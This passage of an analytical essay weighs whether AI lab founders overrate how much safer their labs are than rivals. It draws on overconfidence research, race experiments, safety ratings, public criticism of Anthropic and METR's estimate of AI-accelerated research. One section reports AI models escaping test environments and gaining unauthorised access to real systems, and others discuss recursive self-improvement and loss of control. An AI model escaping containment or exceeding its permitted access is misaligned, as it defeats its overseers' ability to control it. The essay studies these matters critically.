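Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, compared people's predictions with actual behavior to test whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of others. In one study, 83% of students predicted that they would buy a flower in a charity sale, and they expected 56% of their peers to buy one. In fact, 43% did. In another, students expected to give away $2.44 of a $5 payment and expected others to give $1.83, while students who received the money gave $1.53. Participants overestimated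 other people somewhat and themselves much more.

An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, concludes that, in general, people predict their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own. It reports a gap between people's predictions about themselves and their predictions about their peers for donating to charity, cooperating in an experiment and voting.

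On this evidence, a founder who exaggerates the safety gap has probably judged her rivals fairly accurately but overrated her own lab. Suppose she expects a 30% risk from a rival and a 20% risk from her own lab. If she is right about the rival but her own lab's risk will actually be 27% after years of competition, the gap is 3 points instead of 10. OpenAI fits this pattern, since some of its founders later lost confidence in it, but it is only one case, and those founders had started competing labs.

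Moore and Healy's theory can partly explain the results on moral traits without assuming vanity. Ordinary decency is common, so it is more like an easy quiz than a hard one, and honesty is hard to observe in other people. Moore and Healy note that people overplace themselves more on honesty than on friendliness, which is easy to observe. A lab's leaders know which safety concerns they have discussed in private, but they see little of their rivals beyond products and announcements.

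Labs can also disagree about what safety means. *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995) reported three studies in which people tended to define success in ways that favoured themselves when they were under pressure to protect their self-esteem, but not otherwise. Founders may do something similar. Amodei has emphasised Anthropic's research and safeguards policy, while Safe Superintelligence's founders have emphasised their lack of products. The founders of each lab could sincerely believe that theirs is the safest by the measure they prefer.

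### Competitors who selected themselves

Overrating oneself matters most if it leads people to enter competitions they should avoid. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Camerer and Lovallo tested this with a game about starting a business. In each round, the members of a group privately decided whether to enter a market with room for a limited number of winners. The winners shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. If there was room for four winners, nine entrants would break even as a group, because the five losers would lose $50 in total, as much as the winners gained. With ten entrants, the average entrant would lose money.

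Camerer and Lovallo ranked entrants by chance in some rounds and by skill, such as performance on a trivia test, in others. More people entered when rank depended on skill. Players also forecast how many others would enter, which helped rule out the possibility that they had overlooked the competition. They expected many rivals and entered anyway, apparently because each expected to beat them.

The effect was larger in groups whose members had volunteered after reading a notice that said skill would help them win. These players seem to have recognized that they were good at trivia but overlooked that the same notice had attracted the other players too. Camerer and Lovallo called this mistake *reference group neglect*, in which a good player compares herself with the public instead of with other people who also thought they were good.

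Founders of labs that recruit for concern about safety can easily make the same mistake. Suppose the average software engineer scores 50 on some scale of concern about AI risk, and people who join a safety-minded lab score 80. The lab's founder may notice how unusual her staff are and conclude that her lab is 30 points more careful than the industry. But if her closest rival also recruited people by promising to benefit humanity, its staff may score 75, and the difference relevant to her decision is then 5 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence have all appealed to people with similar worries.

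Real entrepreneurs also judge their own ventures more favourably than similar ones. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed 2,994 entrepreneurs and found that 81% gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, while only 39% gave businesses like theirs in general a chance that high.

The evidence for reference group neglect is mixed, however. Moore and Healy recruited participants with a notice headed "Tons o' Trivia", and recognised that it might attract enthusiasts who rated themselves too highly against others. But before each quiz, participants on average expected the same score, 5.36 points, for themselves and for the other person. Other experimenters have argued that people like to bet on their own skill because they enjoy using it, even when they don't overrate it.

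Collins's *Overconfidence* describes later experiments by Moore and others in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. Building a frontier lab looks hard to almost everyone, which should discourage entry, but it may have looked easier to people who had just led the training of GPT-3. Even if the founders' technical confidence was well earned, it would make them more likely to enter without making their labs any safer than OpenAI.

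### A race between two companies

Unlike these experiments, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which Fernández Domingos and Han published in July 2026, involved a race in which speed traded off against safety. They recruited people online, paired them and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move advanced a player 1 step and an Unsafe move 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gave it an expected length of nine rounds.

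Unsafe moves also paid slightly more in each round, but most of the money was in the 100-point prize (£2) for the player who was ahead at the end. The winner then risked losing everything, with a probability equal to a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe. For example, if the maximum was 60%, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of ending with nothing. Losers kept their small earnings however often they had played Unsafe.

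*Falling Behind* compared maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. The table shows how often the 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe from the second round on. The other columns, calculated from the rules, show a player's expected earnings in points if each player sticks to one move throughout.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
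| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Even with a 90% chance of losing everything, a player whose rival is always Unsafe earns slightly more by also playing Unsafe than by staying Safe. When both players are Safe, each also has a reason to switch. In a nine-round race at the 60% maximum, a single Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe wins the prize and raises expected earnings from 59 points to about 103. Participants therefore had strong reasons to take risks that they fully understood.

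The experiment did not confirm the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. They expected fewer Unsafe choices at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices either. The experimenters added the 10% condition after the early results did not match their model. Players took more risks in that condition, but the difference was only narrowly statistically significant.

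They then looked for other patterns in the data, and the clearest was that players copied their rivals. When a player had chosen Safe in one round, seeing the rival choose Unsafe nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe in the next, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. In one analysis, a pattern this strong would arise by chance 4.8% of the time if position had no effect, but in another the figure was 11.3%. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggested that those further behind were slightly less likely to choose it again. Because each choice also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race, none of these patterns proves cause and effect. The results give fairly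 good reason to expect recklessness to spread between competitors, but only weak evidence that the one behind is more reckless.

That August, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, while the rates for seven models ranged from 17% to 83%. The models also differed in how they reacted to being behind. A separate check found that another, smaller model could recite the rules almost perfectly but usually failed to keep track of the state of the race, so the choices are weak evidence of whether any model values safety. In the new analysis of the human players, the rival's last move was again the best predictor of the next choice.

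Both players in this race faced the same risks under the same rules, so neither could believe that a win by the other would be more dangerous. More than half of their choices were still Unsafe. Even without optimism of either kind, a race can therefore produce the harm termed the race cost in the entry model. Comparative optimism would add to the pressure, as it did in the race models.

### From volunteers to founders

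The most obvious difference between the founders and these participants is that the founders know more about their competitors, since several of them helped build OpenAI before starting rivals to it. Moore and Small (2007) found that accurate information about other people's performance weakens people's belief that they are above or below average. Founders who have worked at a rival should therefore make smaller errors of this kind than students guessing about strangers. But their knowledge of the rival goes out of date after they leave, while they continue to learn about their own lab.

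Founders also get much less feedback than Moore and Healy's participants, who saw their marks 18 times and still made the same errors. A founder may never learn whether her lab was safer, because even a careless lab will very often go a year without a catastrophe.

Money and status probably make the founders' judgments worse. Participants in the quiz experiment lost money if they overrated themselves, whereas founders can gain investment and staff by persuading others that their lab is the responsible one, which is easier if they believe it. Knowing about the bias may not help them much. In one set of surveys, people who had rated themselves better than average read a description of how the bias could have affected them and still insisted that their ratings were accurate.

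Averages over hundreds of people can't show that any particular founder is wrong. Some labs may be safer than others, just as some drivers are better than most. But founders are a highly selected group, and in the entry model, selection alone produced large overestimates even though the pool of possible founders was unbiased. If people in that pool also tend to think too well of their own conduct, the two errors add up.

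The race experiment applies less directly to AI founders. Its players risked a few pounds and could ruin only themselves, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm the loser and everyone outside the race. Founders may be more careful because more is at stake. They also have reputations to protect and can talk to one another, which the players could not. But their race has lasted for years, giving them many more chances to see a rival cut corners and decide to do the same.

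The finding that people predict others' conduct more accurately than their own is easier to apply. When a founder predicts that her lab will hold back a profitable but unsafe model, she is making the kind of forecast that the students in Epley and Dunning's experiments got wrong. Her forecast would probably be more accurate if she asked what companies in that position usually do and assumed that her own would do the same unless something specific, such as a binding legal commitment, prevented it.

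## Comparisons of the labs' safety

If the founders resemble the people in these experiments, they probably exaggerate how much safer their own labs are. But some labs may still be safer than others. Outside raters who have compared the labs rank Anthropic first, but give it low marks.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, publishes grades for AI companies twice a year. Seven experts volunteered to grade nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The graders included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who co-wrote two of the race models described earlier.

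The panel used 37 indicators in six domains. Ten concern information sharing, nine concern current harms and six concern risk assessment. Safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability have four each. The reviewers worked from public material and an optional survey of the companies. Scores follow the American grading scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Existential safety |
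|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – | F |

Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points, or about one step on the grading scale. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, so its fall from C+ to C may reflect a very small change.

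Anthropic and OpenAI received the same grade for existential safety, the domain closest to the founders' warnings, though Anthropic was slightly ahead, since it led every domain except risk assessment. Its largest leads were in governance (B against C) and current harms (B- against C). The current harms domain includes matters such as military contracts, which can change a company's overall grade without changing its chance of losing control of an advanced AI.

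The Institute writes that no company scored above a C- in existential safety, although the best grade in its table is a D+. The reviewers called the companies' efforts in this area "entirely inadequate". They also questioned two popular approaches, studying a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention".

### A second rating

SaferAI, another nonprofit, rated how well the leading companies had identified and prepared for possible catastrophes, such as bioterrorism. Anthropic again came first, with 35 points out of 100, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). If both nonprofits relied mainly on the same published policies, the second rating adds little evidence beyond the first.

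Anthropic also received a C+ from the Future of Life Institute in July 2025, so its grade did not change in a year. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the companies' models grew more powerful over the same period. Even if the reviewers applied the same standard each time, the risk could have risen while the grade for safety practices stayed the same.

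### Models that escaped their tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) also reported that agents from leading labs had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, and it blamed the companies for failing to police themselves or design safe experiments.

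The lab with the fewest announced incidents isn't necessarily the safest, because the count also depends on how much a lab tests, how closely it looks for incidents and how many it discloses. Suppose one lab runs 100,000 tests, its models escape in ten of them, and it announces all ten. Another lab runs 10,000 tests and its models escape in four, but it notices only two of the escapes and announces one. The first lab has announced ten times as many incidents, although the second lab's models escape four times as often per test.

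The kind of test matters too, because a model that a lab has asked to break into a practice system has more opportunity to break into a real one. Labs may also share contractors, and one badly built test environment from a shared supplier could let both labs' models escape. The two incidents would be better evidence about the supplier than about either lab. A lab that has announced no incidents may have safer models or may just have run fewer tests.

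The incidents are still weak evidence against a very large difference in how well Anthropic and OpenAI contain their models, though they are not evidence about which lab is better. If Anthropic's precautions had made an escape ten times less likely than at OpenAI, it would be a little surprising for both labs to report one in the same summer.

### The "MisAnthropic" statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signed statement declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using its image of safety to attract investors, employees and the public while trying to amass power.

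At least 80 people had signed the petition when The National published *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), and the number later passed 1,000. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Other signatories include Nate Soares, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

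The first charge concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human involvement. The signatories complain that Anthropic warns about this "yet races to build it first". According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the Center adds that Anthropic presents the same process to investors as a core advantage.

Good evidence supports this charge. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's filing for the share sale described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of its model Claude helps to build the next. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. Anthropic had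 moved towards full recursive self-improvement but had not reached it, because that would need no human help.

The second charge, also true, is that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to unilaterally stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. But the *AI Safety Index* reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges, so the charge does little to distinguish Anthropic from its main rivals.

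The third charge, that Anthropic lobbied for rules that suit it, is more disputed. *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that the Center accuses Anthropic of resisting SB 1047 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and the AEGIS Act. The Center also alleges that the company privately argued for federal rules to override state ones. Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but never formally endorsed it. In 2025 it publicly supported SB 53, a Californian law that makes companies disclose their safety practices. The Center replies that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans.

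### How much the signatures prove

The signatories agreed on the statement for different reasons. *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) argues that the statement is vague enough for almost anyone to sign. Verdon, for example, worries that Anthropic will use regulation to hold back its competitors, which has little to do with whether its AI is dangerous. Nathan Lambert, an advocate of openly available models, thinks that Anthropic seeks power, but he declined to sign because he found the statement too strong.

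The number of signatures could also understate agreement with the statement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote that numerous AI safety groups agreed privately but feared losing relationships or funding. The Center's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* claims that Anthropic's leadership is roughly the only funder of the field. Outsiders cannot check how many groups stayed silent, and Hendrycks was promoting his own statement. But if the funding ties are anywhere near that strong, they are a reason to discount praise of Anthropic from groups that hope for its founders' money.

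If the Future of Life Institute has a bias, it is the opposite one. Its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the statement, as did David Krueger, one of the Index's seven reviewers. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tegmark calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on recursive self-improvement. The institute's Index had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier.

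These judgments can both be right. The Index mostly concerns practices that should lower the risk from a lab's own AI (r_own in the entry model), while Tegmark's complaint is mostly about the race cost, *d*. The most careful lab could also speed up the race the most, particularly if it is very good at building AI.

Hendrycks says the coalition is united by fear of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", which is how critics see comparative optimism. The signatories reject Anthropic's claim to be safe, but they also write that its rivals are racing towards the same goal. They do not claim that any rival would be safer, and they leave open whether Anthropic is safer than the others.

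### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. The next day, Amodei promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe. He did not address the charges one by one in his message, which is reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

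Amodei was more specific in a television interview that day. He said AI had allowed the company to go from 60 miles an hour to 200, but it might choose to drive at 90 and use the rest of its new capacity to build models properly. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would be holding back a great deal but still moving 50% faster than before. Unlike Amodei, his critics were comparing Anthropic's speed with what would be safe rather than with what it could reach.

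A comparative defence is easier to support. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that when a researcher resigned over safety in September, Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Its place in the Index and in SaferAI's rating supports this. Anthropic could add that the charges about weakened pledges also apply to its main rivals, and that it backed SB 53. It said it dropped its promise to stop alone because, if it did stop, developers with weaker protections could set the pace.

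Anthropic has been more cautious in writing to investors, whom it would be risky to mislead. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes the company's warning that there can be "no assurance" that its safeguards will prove adequate. Companies routinely list even unlikely risks in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect, but it does show that the company does not claim to have solved the safety problem.

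### Safest of the group and far from safe

A lab can be safer than its rivals and still not be safe enough. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this distinction about Anthropic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He thinks Anthropic looks great if its approaches can solve the problem of AI safety, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder.

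Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, believes that the company is trying its best and that the risk from present models is low. But he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and he wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports.

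The value of a careful lab's advantage also depends on how hard the problem is. The table gives invented risks for the three scenarios Anthropic's founders described.

| Scenario | Risk if a careful lab is first | Risk if a careless lab is first | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is fairly easy | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| Safety is hard but possible | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| Safety is essentially impossible | 97% | 99% | 2 points |

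Being careful makes a large difference only in the middle scenario. If all three are equally likely, the average gap is 11 points, just above the 10 points the founder in the entry model needed with a one in four chance of winning. If the middle scenario has only a 10% chance and the other two are equally likely, the gap falls to about 4 points and she should stay out. Her lab's practices and grade would be the same in both cases.

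At 11 points, the careful lab's AI still has an average 39% chance of causing a catastrophe. In the entry model, a founder who is certain that rivals will build advanced AI can ignore that figure. It matters more to the public, because governments can try to stop every lab, and a risk that high would be a reason to do so.

In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build something that threatens everyone because one can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so has a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. On this view, a lab that justifies building AI by calling it inevitable should be judged partly by how hard it tries to make AI less inevitable, which the ratings barely cover.

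### Why grades do not measure the safety gap

Nobody knows how to convert a grade into a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 points over OpenAI might correspond to a difference of 20 percentage points in that probability, or to almost no difference. The grades mostly reflect what companies have written, published and set up. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

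Written rules can also fail when following them would cost a lab money. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors and is meant to help them put safety ahead of profit. But NPR reports that the seven co-founders could dissolve the trust if they all agreed and a majority of voting shareholders supported them. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could join forces against the trust in a dispute over delaying a model. Reviewers who grade the trust today cannot observe what it would do in that dispute.

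The size of the gap also depends on which rival would otherwise win. Anthropic leads xAI by about 2 points in the Index, more than five times its lead over OpenAI. If Anthropic closed, its customers and researchers would probably go mainly to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so Anthropic should compare itself with them. A founder who chooses xAI for the comparison makes her own lab's safety advantage look larger.

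The labs' safety rankings change quickly. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Rankings that change this fast are a weak guide to how the labs will compare when someone builds dangerous AI.

The grades are even harder to interpret because labs influence one another. If rivals copy a lab's good practices, as Amodei hopes they will, their grades rise and the measured gap shrinks, even though the lab has made everyone safer. A small gap between Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore mean either that Anthropic's strategy has failed to make Anthropic much safer or that it has made OpenAI safer too.

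### What would measure it

A better comparison would start with an outside group giving the same tasks to every lab's most capable models, including those used only internally, and recording how often each model exceeds its instructions. The group would have to keep the tasks secret so that no lab could train for them. It would also need to compare models of similar ability, since a weak model may stay within its limits only because it cannot get past them.

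Tests that compare labs' models need to be large if bad behaviour is rare. Suppose one lab's models take a seriously unauthorised action once in 10,000 tasks and another's do so twice. By a standard statistical calculation, a tester would need to run about 235,000 tasks per lab to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In a few hundred tasks, the tester would probably see no incidents from either lab's models.

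Labs could also report real incidents under a common rule, along with the hours their models had worked, which would turn raw counts into rates. Amodei has supported placing independent evaluators inside the labs. If several labs gave the same evaluators equal access, the evaluators could check that each lab counted incidents the same way.

Evaluators could then look at decisions that cost money. If two labs' models failed the same test, and one lab delayed its release by three months while the other released on schedule, outsiders would learn more from that difference than from both labs' written policies. A single case could be luck, but ten such cases would give them a fair idea of how each lab behaves under pressure.

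None of this would settle how the labs would handle an AI far more capable than today's. Hubinger worries about superintelligence that emerges from recursive self-improvement, and a lab whose current models behave well might still lose control of that. The best available way to compare the labs on this risk may be to ask informed people with no stake in any of them to estimate, for each lab that might build such an AI first, the chance of catastrophe if it does. Their answers would be guesses, but they would address the quantity on which the founders' decision depends.

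## Case histories of whether these labs sped up development

Estimating how much harm a lab does by leaving everyone less time for safety work requires asking how AI would have developed without the lab or its founders. Ratings of the lab's safety practices are little help with this. Anthropic's founders are the best documented case, partly because people who share their worries have searched their record for damage. One critic in the AI safety community calls them "moderate accelerationists", meaning that they repeatedly sped AI up while giving safety as the reason. The critic argues that they did so much harm by scaling up language models at OpenAI and then founding a competitor that nothing they did later could make up for it, but admits to presenting only one side.

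### Scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI

Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, the work grew partly out of a safety project. In 2017 one of Amodei's teams taught a simulated agent to do backflips by having people choose the better of two attempts. Amodei wanted to try this method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, on a model that could discuss human values, but the language models of the time were too weak. So his researchers trained larger ones, up to GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

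In January 2020, Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, who all later co-founded Anthropic, published the scaling laws, which describe how models improve with size, data and computing power. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Amodei wanted to train it on all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when other researchers thought a few dozen chips was a lot.

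Some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should go as fast as possible and then delay the release, to allow time to make the model safe before less careful rivals caught up. This was comparative optimism applied to a single project. The plan relied on OpenAI holding the model back, and it failed when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Amodei reportedly felt that Altman had misled him.

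The case that this work sped up AI development is strong. Hao reports that an enlarged GPT-2 helped persuade Bill Gates, the last holdout at Microsoft, to support a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. After GPT-3 came out, the head of Google's research division urged his staff to pool their computing power for one giant model, DeepMind moved resources to language models, and researchers at Meta asked their managers to do the same. The critic guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later.

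Defenders of the work have argued that somebody else would soon have done it, and that waiting was also dangerous. If developers had kept their models small while chips improved, someone could later have scaled up suddenly, leaving society little time to adjust. Paul Christiano, who invented the feedback method and later became a trustee of Anthropic, thinks in hindsight that this danger was real. He guesses that reducing it was worth more than all the extra work the AI safety community would have done if progress had been slower. But buying chips encourages manufacturers to make more, so scaling up early adds to the hardware that someone could later use.

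The claim that development was inevitable is weaker here than in any later episode. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, and had far more money than OpenAI, yet its leaders did not commit to one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Hao concludes that no other company would have put so much money into scaling at the time. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion without a clear picture of what the money would produce.

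The same facts limit the blame due to Anthropic's founders. If rival executives mostly ignored GPT-3, the race began with ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched almost two years after Amodei and his colleagues left. Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford, who created GPT-1, would probably have continued scaling without them, though perhaps more slowly. But ChatGPT depended on large language models and the feedback method, and the future founders had helped develop both. They may plausibly have brought ChatGPT forward by a year or more, though nobody can separate their contribution from that of their colleagues.

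### Claude in 2022

Anthropic finished training its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022, according to TIME. (Anthropic says it was the spring.) Claude was far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, but he kept it for internal safety testing because he feared that a release would start a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. TIME estimated that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision had been right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

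A lab may speed up development even while holding a product back. Some accounts of ChatGPT's launch say that OpenAI hurried partly because it expected a rival chatbot from Anthropic. TIME's article does not give this reason, although the reporter interviewed Amodei and nine of his senior employees. The claim should carry little weight without testimony from people who were at OpenAI, since only they could confirm what its leaders were thinking.

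If the claim is true, Anthropic accelerated its rival just by having a chatbot that OpenAI knew about, and keeping Claude private could not have prevented that. The effect was probably small, since OpenAI already had the main components of ChatGPT and had been selling access to GPT-3 for two years. Suppose OpenAI launched ChatGPT three months sooner than it otherwise would have. If a year of extra safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, as in the example used with the entry model, losing three months of that work raises the risk by 1.25 points, which is half the increase from racing that the founder in that example could accept.

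Anthropic's restraint could not have achieved much either. Releasing Claude that summer might have started the frenzy about three months earlier, so holding back delayed it by roughly three months at most. One company willing to release was enough to start it, as in the unilateralist's curse. The decision is better evidence of Amodei's sincerity, because he gave up money and fame when few people outside the company would have known he had a choice.

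### From the edge of the frontier to the front

The scaling laws influenced when Anthropic was founded, because the founders' forecast of rapid progress was also a reason to enter the race soon. One person who left OpenAI with Amodei told Hao that training costs were going to rise so quickly that anyone who wanted to start a competitor was "on a clock".

At first, Anthropic presented itself as a company that would avoid advancing the frontier. It wrote in *Core views* in March 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It added that it had begun deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had shrunk. This passage describes what the company had done so far and doesn't promise to stay behind, but some supporters took it to mean that Anthropic would not release models much more capable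 than its competitors'. Their claim relies on their memory of what they understood, which is much weaker evidence than a written commitment.

In a pitch deck that leaked in April 2023, Anthropic told investors it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time, at a cost of a billion dollars over 18 months. Supporters who believed the company meant to stay behind the frontier learned of this plan from the press.

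In July 2023, Anthropic's Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT. TIME reported that Claude 3, released in March 2024, was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. That October, Anthropic became the first company to release an agent that could operate a web browser, although the agent worked poorly. By 2026 it had Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models on Anthropic's own capability index. That trend had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it.

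The critic concedes that none of the releases up to 2024 was a major advance on the best existing systems, and that Anthropic had been less reckless than OpenAI about releasing models, but still considers Anthropic reckless. In the TIME interview, Amodei defended Anthropic with the argument from *Core views* that safety research requires studying powerful systems. This explains why Anthropic trains frontier models, but not why it sells them, unless the sales are needed to pay for the research.

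Without Anthropic, other companies would probably have built models as good as Claude only a little later. In November 2026, Amodei said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. So if rivals' plans do not depend on Anthropic, its release of the best model available brings that level of capability forward by a few months at most.

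OpenAI's and Google's plans probably do depend on competition from Anthropic, but we can't tell how much from release dates. If that competition made them work 10% faster, they would do 36 months of work in less than 33 and reach dangerous capabilities more than three months early. The labs would still release their models a few months apart, so comparing release dates would not show the speedup. The closeness of the race is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's presence makes little difference.

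### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

Anthropic let an outside group, METR, work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to measure how much its AI research and development was accelerating. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff examined scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. The result surprised the team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration.

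Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Taking the other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, though it was again very uncertain. If the effects of the different causes add together, Anthropic would be improving its models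 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, and 2 times as fast with it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It heard that AI mostly assists human researchers, but saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for a company. For example, if a researcher spends half her time writing code and AI makes that half 12 times as fast, she finishes her work only 1.8 times as fast.

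Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day, but said this almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, pointed out that nobody had audited Anthropic's figures and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, argued that eight times as much code still implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, if code quality has not fallen. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

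METR's estimate has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in general, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends on the choice of data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included every developer's models gave 1.4. But further automation could make the true acceleration higher than METR's estimate.

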